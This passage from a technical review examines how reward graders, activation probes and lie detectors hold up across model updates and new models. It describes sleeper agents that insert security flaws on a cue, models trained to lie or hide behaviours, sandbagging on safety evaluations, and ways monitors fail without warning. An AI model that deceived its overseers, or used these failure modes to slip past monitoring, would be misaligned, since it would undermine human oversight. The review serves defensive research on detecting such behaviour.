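| After round 2 | round-1 agent | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | round-2 agent | 88.1% | 91.0% |

These figures are more consistent with limited room for improvement than with over-optimisation. Of the 134 test tasks, the last agent failed 16 without the grader, and best-of-16 selection reduced its failures by 4. The original agent failed 47, and selection also reduced its failures by 4, even though its grader was trained on that agent's own play. The largest gain came when an agent used a grader trained on its predecessor's play. A grader can evidently remain useful after one round of improvement in the agent, at least for choosing among a few candidates, but these differences rest on a handful of games.

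### Labels for correctness

A grader can instead learn whether a person or another language model would judge a step correct. That judgement doesn't depend on which model continues the solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the name "process reward model" for both kinds of grader, so users can't tell from the name alone what the score means.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that correctness is a property of the reasoning and shouldn't vary with the policy. Labels based on a model's continuations do vary with it. The model may fix a mistake later, which gives a wrong step a good label, or make an error later, which gives a correct step a bad one.

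To measure how much the choice of model matters, Xie and colleagues had seven Qwen models label the same human-checked steps. The models' F1 scores against the human labels (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. Larger models didn't produce better labels. The best came from a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, while a general-purpose model with 32 billion scored 0.55. They then used a judge model to discount successes in which the continuation explicitly corrected the step. The range narrowed to between 0.68 and 0.73, so self-correction seems to account for most of the disagreement between labelling models.

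In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained graders on three types of label. They tested how well each grader found the first wrong step in a solution and how well it chose among eight solutions from a Qwen maths model.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
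| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels produced clearly the best results for finding errors, with under a third of the data, but the worst results in best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often reach the right answer through faulty steps, so a grader that overlooks those faults can still choose answers well. The graders' best-of-8 scores differ only slightly, and all are below the 66.2% achieved by taking the most common of the eight answers.

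Their remedy was to keep only the solutions where the continuation labels and the judge model agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. *Athena* (2025) keeps only the steps that a weak and a strong model label the same way. This discards steps that only the strong model can recover from, where the chance of success is likely to differ widely between models.

Correctness labels don't depend on which model finishes the solution, but the grader still has to score unfamiliar text when a new model writes the solutions. The labels also omit how likely the model is to finish a given route, which a search may need. Both routes in the earlier table are correct, so a perfect correctness grader scores them equally, although $\pi_2$ is twice as likely to finish the long one as the other.

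### One grader with several models

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tests reuse most directly. It applies the same graders to solutions from six models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The main grader is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on their filtered labels. The second is ReasonEval, which also checks for redundant steps.

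| Model | Accuracy, one attempt | Best-of-64, Qwen grader | Best-of-64, ReasonEval | Brier score, Qwen grader | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 29.0% | 0.241 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 0.205 | 0.121 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 73.4% | 0.154 | 0.127 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 75.0% | 0.101 | 0.082 |
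| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 53.0% | 0.161 | 0.089 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 62.8% | 0.148 | 0.083 |

The Qwen grader helped all six models choose better answers, so its ranking carried over well. Its scores were much less reliable as probabilities, especially for the weakest model. This is partly because a grader trained to recognise correct steps can score a step correctly and still overestimate a weak model's chance of finishing the problem. But the error was not always larger for weaker models. On harder competition problems (AIME), the Brier score was worst for R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest of the six there, and best for Llama-3.2-1B.

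ReasonEval helped three models and hurt the other three, lowering R1-Llama-8B's accuracy by 14 points. Testing it only with the small Qwen model would not have revealed this harm.

Accurate probabilities matter when a system uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, reaching a chance $C$ of at least one success takes

$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

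attempts. For $C = 99\%$, that is 2 attempts at $p = 0.9$ and 13 at $p = 0.3$. In the earlier example, the perfect grader for $\pi_1$ would allow $\pi_2$ two attempts, which gives it a 51% chance of success instead of 99%.

Park and colleagues saw an extreme version of this. Before a model has written anything, the grader's only input is the question, so it gave all six models the same number of attempts, an average of about one out of a possible 64. Llama-3.2-1B then scored 22.8%, no better than with a single attempt. With a recalibrated grader, it scored 46.2% and used 64% of the attempts.

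Recalibration means fine-tuning the grader on the target model's success rates, which produces a new grader for that one model. For each model, Park and colleagues collected eight solutions to each of 500 problems, then eight continuations from every step. At 20 steps per solution, that comes to 640,000 continuations. Checking a grader takes far fewer continuations. Qiao and colleagues used 1,000 partial solutions with 16 continuations each, or 16,000 continuations, for each of their four benchmarks. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) recommends this kind of check, on solutions that the target model writes.

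Search is a harder test than best-of-N, because a wrong score at any step can cause a good solution to be discarded. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested seven graders with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that graders are hard to generalise across models. With the Llama model, searches guided by three of the graders did worse than taking the most common answer.

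Their results point at least as much to differences in the graders' overall quality. The same three graders also did poorly with the Qwen model, and three others worked well with both models. Only the smallest Skywork grader was useful with one model and poor with the other. Two of the three weak graders were built on Llama-3.1-8B itself but still did poorly with the Llama model. The grader from Zhang and colleagues worked with that model even though its labels came from Qwen models.

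Reuse can also work across both models and subjects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, used a grader trained on maths to choose among eight programs from each of two code-writing models. On HumanEval+, a programming test, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.0% for the 7B model and from 82.9% to 91.5% for the 32B model. Both gains were larger than those from majority voting. Their labelling method keeps only steps where several models agree on the location of the error, which may have helped. But the grader and both code-writing models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so the study tests reuse across sizes and subjects but not across families.

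## Probes kept in place after the model is updated

Unlike a grader of reasoning steps, which can read text from any model, a probe reads activations, so its weights are meaningful only in the coordinates of the model it was trained on. A probe should be easiest to reuse on an updated copy of that model, which has the same layers and activation width. The old probe runs on the updated copy without an error message, so an operator may not notice that the probe's predictions have become worse.

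### What an update does to the coordinates

Nothing in training requires a language model's activations to keep the same coordinates. In principle, someone could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust the weights to cancel the rotation. The model would write the same text, but the old probe's scores would be meaningless. Real updates start from the old weights and usually move the activations much less.

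How much a model's activations change depends on the kind of update. *Quantization* stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. It is meant to preserve the model's outputs, and the activations mostly change by rounding error. Fine-tuning is not meant to preserve outputs, and usually nothing in it penalises changes to the activations. To reduce computing costs, a form of fine-tuning called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains only a small set of extra weights, which the operator can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantized model. Developers now make small reasoning models by *distillation*, which in this case means fine-tuning a model on many answers from a stronger one.

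A probe's verdicts can change even when the model's weights don't. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the number format and how many prompts were processed together, both of which alter the rounding. At the end of the prompt, no probe's accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. Rounding can also change which word the model generates next. In generated text, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced different words, compared with at most 0.15% where the words were the same. Much larger changes on identical prompts after an update therefore come from the update itself.

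### Misuse probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Their tests change only the inputs, so the results show how much a probe's performance can drop in deployment before anyone updates the model.

Their simplest probe, which averages over every token of the prompt, missed 13.7% of short cyberattack requests. It missed 99.1% when the researchers placed such requests in very long prompts full of code. A 100-token request makes up one ten-thousandth of a million-token prompt, so it hardly changes the average.

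The researchers instead selected a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, although it had trained only on short prompts. A third design, which adds up the highest single-token scores, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a million tokens give many chances for a high score. The researchers had set the thresholds on validation data that contained no long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but required 22 times the resources.

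### Frozen probes through twelve kinds of update

The frozen probes in Duan's study came from two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The term "refusal-compliance" is misleading, because that probe separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound unsafe, whether or not the model refuses them.

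Duan tested twelve kinds of update, five quantization and seven fine-tuning, though three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen. Duan trained probes at six layers, five per layer, each on a different subsample of the data. Each combination of model, task, update, layer and subsample counts as one cell, for a total of 2,520.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
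|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the extra weights made no difference, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning, not from how the operator serves the model. In a small additional check, probes that read the model's response lost more than probes that read the prompt (0.082 versus 0.030).

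The task affected probe performance about as much as the update did. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the personal-information cells, 36% of the harmful-request ones, 21% of the high-stakes ones and 8% of the refusal-compliance ones. Duan suggests that the personal-information probes are fragile partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to handle such information differently, which probably changed what the probes read.

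These percentages are less certain than the large number of cells suggests, because the main grid contains only eight separate fine-tuning runs, four on each model. Cells that differ only in layer or subsample share an updated model, and the merged versions reuse the same LoRA weights. The grid is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can ruin a probe, but weak evidence about how often it does.

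The information usually survives in the updated model. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in 42 cells. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, called *realignment*. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that turns each new activation $x'$ back into something close to the old one, $x$. The old probe then scores $Ax'$:

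$$s = \sigma\big(w^\top A x' + b\big), \qquad A x'_i \approx x_i \ \text{ for the paired prompts.}$$

In a smaller grid of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70. But realignment brought the personal-information probes, which had lost between 0.13 and 0.15, back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The prompts must be paired correctly, because matrices fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse. The operator therefore has to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a set of stored prompts.

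Duan also built a predictor that ranks probes by how much an update is likely to damage them, using only information available before anyone tests them on the updated model. It did clearly better than a simple lookup table for new kinds of update, but not for a new model. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to test first, but not which to skip.

### How a direction can rotate without hurting the probe

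Four months later, Tsatsos (2026) reported a much more reassuring result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which are models before any chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt it hadn't been trained on.

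Tsatsos also measured how far each successor had rotated the *safety direction*, the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The AUC in brackets in the table is for a new probe trained on the successor itself.

| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled model | Rotation | AUC on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (0.881) | 34.9° | 0.872 (0.899) | 33.6° |
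| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (0.930) | 35.1° | 0.925 (0.948) | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (0.923) | 31.2° | 0.926 (0.951) | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (0.958) | 30.5° | 0.938 (0.948) | 17.1° |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Under distillation, directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt is longer than average, rotated by comparable amounts.

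A two-dimensional example shows how both results can hold. Let the probe's direction $w$ be the horizontal axis. In the base model, safe prompts centre on (0, 0) and unsafe ones on (2, 0), and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The AUC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.92, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose an update moves the centre of the unsafe prompts to (2, 1.15). This rotates the line between the centres by 30° but leaves the horizontal gap at 2. The probe uses only the horizontal coordinate, so its AUC stays at 0.92.

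A rotation lowers the probe's AUC only if it shortens the horizontal gap. If the centre of the unsafe prompts moves to (1.73, 1) instead, it is still 2 away from the safe centre, but the horizontal gap shrinks to cos 30°, or 0.87, of its former length, and the AUC falls to 0.89. The loss is modest because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find. Pure rotation, as in the second version of the example, would have left 82% to 86%. This suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe does not use, although the evidence comes from four model families and the chat models did not show this pattern.

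New probes also scored higher on the successors than on the base models, so comparing an old probe's scores before and after the update understates what is lost by keeping it. On the distilled Llama model, for instance, the old probe scored 0.011 lower than it had on the base model but 0.033 lower than a new probe. Across all eight successors, retraining would have raised the score by a small amount, between 0.006 and 0.033.

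The results also held on OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, where AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The probes were much weaker there even on the base models, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84. A classifier given only the text of the prompts scored 0.64, so some of what transferred may be mostly sensitivity to alarming words.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Duan and Tsatsos largely agree where their studies overlap, although Duan found large drops in about half of the fine-tuning cells and Tsatsos found none in eight fine-tuned models. Duan's most stable task, refusal-compliance, used XSTest with essentially the same labels as Tsatsos. On that task, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 50 of 630 cells. Even if all 50 involved fine-tuning, they would be only 12% of the task's fine-tuning cells.

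Part of the difference between Duan's tasks may be a matter of arithmetic. AUC is compressed near 1, so a probe that starts with a very high AUC can lose a lot of separation before its AUC falls by 0.05. The normal-cloud formula gives the pure rotation that would cause such a fall from each task's median starting point:

| Task | Median AUC before update | Rotation that would cost 0.05 | Cells that lost 0.05 or more |
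|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 36° | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 38° | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 45° | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance (XSTest) | 0.993 | 50° | 8% |

The order matches, but the formula can't be the whole explanation. The probes for personal information and harmful requests tolerate almost the same rotation, yet their failure rates differ widely. The probes in the Tsatsos study also kept working, even though they started at only 0.88 to 0.93.

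Probes can degrade on XSTest too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and saw ordinary probes lose between 5.1 and 9.7 points of AUC, averaged over layers, after LoRA training on a few hundred examples about refusing requests. Bakker and Louizos's probes based on distances to reference examples degraded less. The kind of fine-tuning therefore probably matters too, since a developer's chat training uses a large and varied dataset, while a custom fine-tune can be small and narrow.

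The methods also differ. Duan read the last token of prompts in chat format at six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text and picked the layer that worked best on the base model. The choice of layer alone doesn't explain the stability, because a simpler probe's average loss was at most 0.030 at every layer of every successor.

Running Duan's personal-information probe on the distilled and chat models from the other study would help settle the matter. In the closest existing result, summarised by Shire and Kim, Das and Fioretto found that privacy probes from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers of the chat version. On current evidence, a probe for harmful requests will probably still rank prompts well after a developer's own chat training or distillation. The same should not be assumed of a privacy probe, or of any probe after a small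 custom fine-tune.

### Truthfulness probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes for truthfulness also seem to keep working after chat training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to two fine-tuned versions. On six sets of statements, the transferred probes' accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of probes trained on the fine-tuned versions.

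The direction that controls refusal didn't carry over in the same way. The chat model refused every harmless request when the researchers added its own refusal direction to its activations, but only 8% when they added the base model's direction. Base models refuse some requests, but chat training develops the behaviour much further, so a change in the direction isn't surprising. This doesn't contradict Duan's result for refusal-compliance, because that probe detects whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model is about to refuse.

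Interpretability researchers have tested the same kind of reuse with a larger tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. A common test replaces a layer's activations with these approximations and measures how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. Tsatsos summarises two such studies. Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version, where it preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. But the same approach reconstructed the activations poorly for the first Gemma 2B model.

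Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse across three model families. The dictionary entries were still relevant but activated in different patterns. A good overall reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a single entry still responds to the same inputs, so an entry used as a detector should be checked individually.

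### When the old threshold stops working

An old threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks prompts well. Shire and Kim note that Duan doesn't report the false-positive rate that the old threshold produces after an update, and they measured this rate themselves. For each of 16 public updates, they trained a probe on the old model, picked its best layer, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then changed only the model. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 tests.

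The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its first chat version, which raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service with a million harmless prompts a day would get about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. AUC fell only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and no AUC in the 18 tests changed by more.

An update can raise a probe's false positive rate without changing its AUC. Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, that threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and it flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The AUC stays the same because the gap between the two groups is still 2.

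| Change to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| −1.3 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |

The Mistral case is much like the second row. Recall, the share of harmful prompts flagged, also rose, from 40% to 79%, so a team that looked only at recall would have thought the update had improved the probe.

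Scores can also move the other way, as in the third row. Between the first two chat versions of Mistral-7B, detection fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous because people can easily mistake fewer alarms for fewer real cases. It happened in only one of the 18 tests, so it is unclear how common it is.

Real updates also change how spread out the scores are. For the nine updates in the second half of the study, Shire and Kim tried to reconstruct the new false-positive rate from simple changes to the old scores, at several layers per model. Shifting the old scores to the new mean gave a rate within a factor of 1.5 of the actual one in 73% of 63 cases. Matching the new standard deviation as well raised this to 90%. The fit was worse when the rate had changed a lot.

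The first half of the study covered updates to base models, mostly their conversion into chat models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of those nine tests. In the second half, which covered mostly updates to existing chat models, it doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. Chat training may be the risky step, but differences in input format confound the comparison. In the first half, the chat models were given plain text without their usual chat format, and in both second-half tests where the rate doubled, the update also changed the input format.

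The content of the training data seems to matter too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model with LoRA on general instructions and on safety data. After general training, the old threshold typically missed its 1% target by a factor of about 1.5, averaged over layers. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the factor was between about 5 and 10. The damage was greatest after only 25 training steps, so even a short fine-tune can make the old threshold unreliable. Each result comes from a single training run.

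A similar problem appears in the study with reassuring results. At their default threshold, the probes Tsatsos trained on the base model flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts when used on the distilled models.

### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim tried Duan's criteria as a warning system, flagging any probe whose AUC had fallen by 0.05 or ended below 0.70. None of the 18 tests triggered a warning. Across all layers in the first half of the study, the criteria caught 1.9% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts crossed the old threshold when run through the new model caught 94% of those cases and correctly cleared 89% of the others.

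To make the repair, the operator scores the same prompts with the old probe on the new model, then moves the threshold until 1% of them score above it. This takes one pass over 1,000 prompts and no new labels. In all nine first-half tests, the repair brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

Those figures average over many random splits of the data, and a single reset is less precise. With 1,000 prompts, only ten lie above a 1% threshold, and chance will often move the true rate by 0.3 percentage points either way. An operator who needs a tighter guarantee needs more prompts. The prompts must also resemble the harmless traffic to which the 1% rate should apply. *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim discuss, found that a similar reset missed its target when the prompts came from a different population.

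Resetting the threshold controls false alarms but can't restore detection that the probe has lost. After the Mistral update, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before. If detection falls too far, the operator needs realignment or a new probe, and must then set the threshold again.

The threshold still needs to be reset after realignment. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of realignment matrix to their updated models, including the LoRA fine-tunes, and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases with ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 with a matrix limited to rotations and reflections. AUC was fine throughout. This is probably because the fit matches activations on average over many prompts, while a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores.

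## Lie detectors tested on prompted lies and on models trained to lie

Updating a model changes the activations that a probe reads, but a lie detector can also fail on an unchanged model if the lies arise in a new way. Developers most want to catch a model that lies for reasons it acquired in training, but nobody has a labelled collection of such lies. Researchers therefore tell ordinary models to lie, or build *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to show a known bad behaviour, such as hiding a goal.

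Most of this research defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. This definition excludes honest mistakes, but it requires researchers to know what the model believes before they can label a statement a lie.

### Probes built from instructions to lie

Researchers usually train lie detectors on contrasting prompts. They give a model the same true statement twice, such as "Copper conducts electricity", once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They record the activations over the statement and fit a linear probe that separates the two sets. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues point out in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that the instruction is sometimes the only difference between the honest and dishonest examples. A probe can then succeed by recognising the instruction.

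The test lies usually come from instructions too, because instructed lies are easy to label. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply in its training data as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, science or history, then tested each probe on the other two subjects. The AUC was 1.0 in all six cases. But every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the test was less varied than the change of subject suggests. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

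### Early successes

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on *sleeper agents*, models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic built a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the activations for the answer "yes" from those for "no". The probe separated prompts that would trigger the flaws from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

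The method worked on every sleeper agent tried, with each direction fitted and tested on the same model. It found no separation in the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training. These tests support reusing the method, but they don't show whether a direction fitted on one model works on another.

The signal was unusually easy to find, as the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic suggests that inserting the cue through training may have made the distinction so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

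In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using contrasting instructions. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probes in scenarios unlike the training data, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. They reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate.

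*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying what looks like an error in the original paper's released code. The original method averages the probe's scores over the tokens of each response, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead took the 99th percentile of token scores pooled across all harmless responses. This gives a different threshold, partly because long responses contribute more tokens. With the threshold set per response, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe and its ranking of the responses stayed the same.

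### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses in seven datasets, all written by the four open models under test or by fine-tuned versions of them. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. In one dataset, for instance, a model contradicts its usual description of itself to win a game.

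*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on contrasting instructions were near chance on most of the datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. The hardest dataset tests whether a model admits to knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A denial counts as a lie if earlier tests showed that the model knows the answer. On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A language model that judged the transcripts was the strongest detector on the benchmark overall, but it couldn't detect these lies either.

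The text of a reply often doesn't show whether it is a lie. For Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Whether that sentence is a lie depends only on whether the model can answer the question.

A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none at the 1% threshold. The ranking is weak evidence that the probe detects lying, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

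Al Zami and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut. They put the same scripted denial after questions the model can answer and after questions nobody can answer, such as private details of real places, and took the average difference in activations between the two cases. The resulting direction separated lies from honest denials with identical wording on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Across the benchmark, when they set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

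### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared lies told on instruction with lies acquired in training. They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe and averages its score over the model's answer.
- The Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied.
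- The unrelated-questions classifier puts 50 fixed yes-or-no questions to the model after its answer. It uses only the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".
- The reasoning judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the answer and the model's written reasoning, then rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

The test of prompted lies used trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Each question appeared once with an instruction to be honest and once with a prompt that encouraged lying, drawn from 64 prompts of each kind. The test covered 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

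They then built 13 model organisms of seven types from two Qwen models. One type assumes the user is female and tailors its answers to that, but denies knowing the user's gender. Others invent academic citations or deliberately get maths problems wrong in English. To train an organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 tidy them up, and fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. The test mixed questions about the hidden behaviour with questions the organism should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's hair colour.

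*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
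| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning judge | – | 0.82 | – | – |

The probes and the classifier had thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary answers. If that rate held on the test questions, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean they caught 5% of lies, and 0.65 would mean 31%. The AUROCs are better. The Apollo probe still ranked a trained lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but few lies scored high enough to cross its threshold.

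The size of the drop depends on the baseline, because the medians for prompted lies don't match the paper's own results for the two Qwen models. On those models, the Apollo probe scored 0.84 and 0.95, the DYL probe 0.88 and 0.93, and the unrelated questions 0.76 and 0.80. The scores of all three detectors fell substantially from either baseline.

Cooney and colleagues retrained each detector on every organism's own activations or probabilities, so a change of coordinates can't explain the failure. Someone who moved a detector from the original Qwen model to an organism without retraining it would also have to deal with that change.

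Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain these failures. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender organism's system prompt, with no extra training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still performed at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they couldn't detect this kind of lie even when it was prompted. The DYL probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning did cause its drop on the trained model.

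### Whether the organisms were lying

All these results assume that the model organisms believe the opposite of what they say. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give several reasons to doubt such assumptions. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, with no intention of misleading Alice. A model playing a secret agent may treat the exchange as fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, the model kept to that identity so firmly that they think it probably believed the claim.

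Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Many were built on Llama-3.3-70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable even before it is turned into a model organism. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, the ordinary Llama model claimed to have them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for the Qwen models.

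When some labels are wrong, a bad lie detector can outscore a good one. Suppose a test has 100 honest answers and labels 100 trained denials as lies, but the model believes 40 of the denials. A perfect lie detector flags only the other 60, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A detector that only recognises topics from the fine-tuning flags all 100 denials and scores 1.00. Results on model organisms that haven't been verified to be lying therefore don't show whether lie detection works.

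Liars' Bench may contain simpler labelling errors too. In one dataset, models give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects when the prompt makes the right answer seem dangerous. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Llama responses. It disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the key is wrong, a truthful answer can be labelled as a lie.

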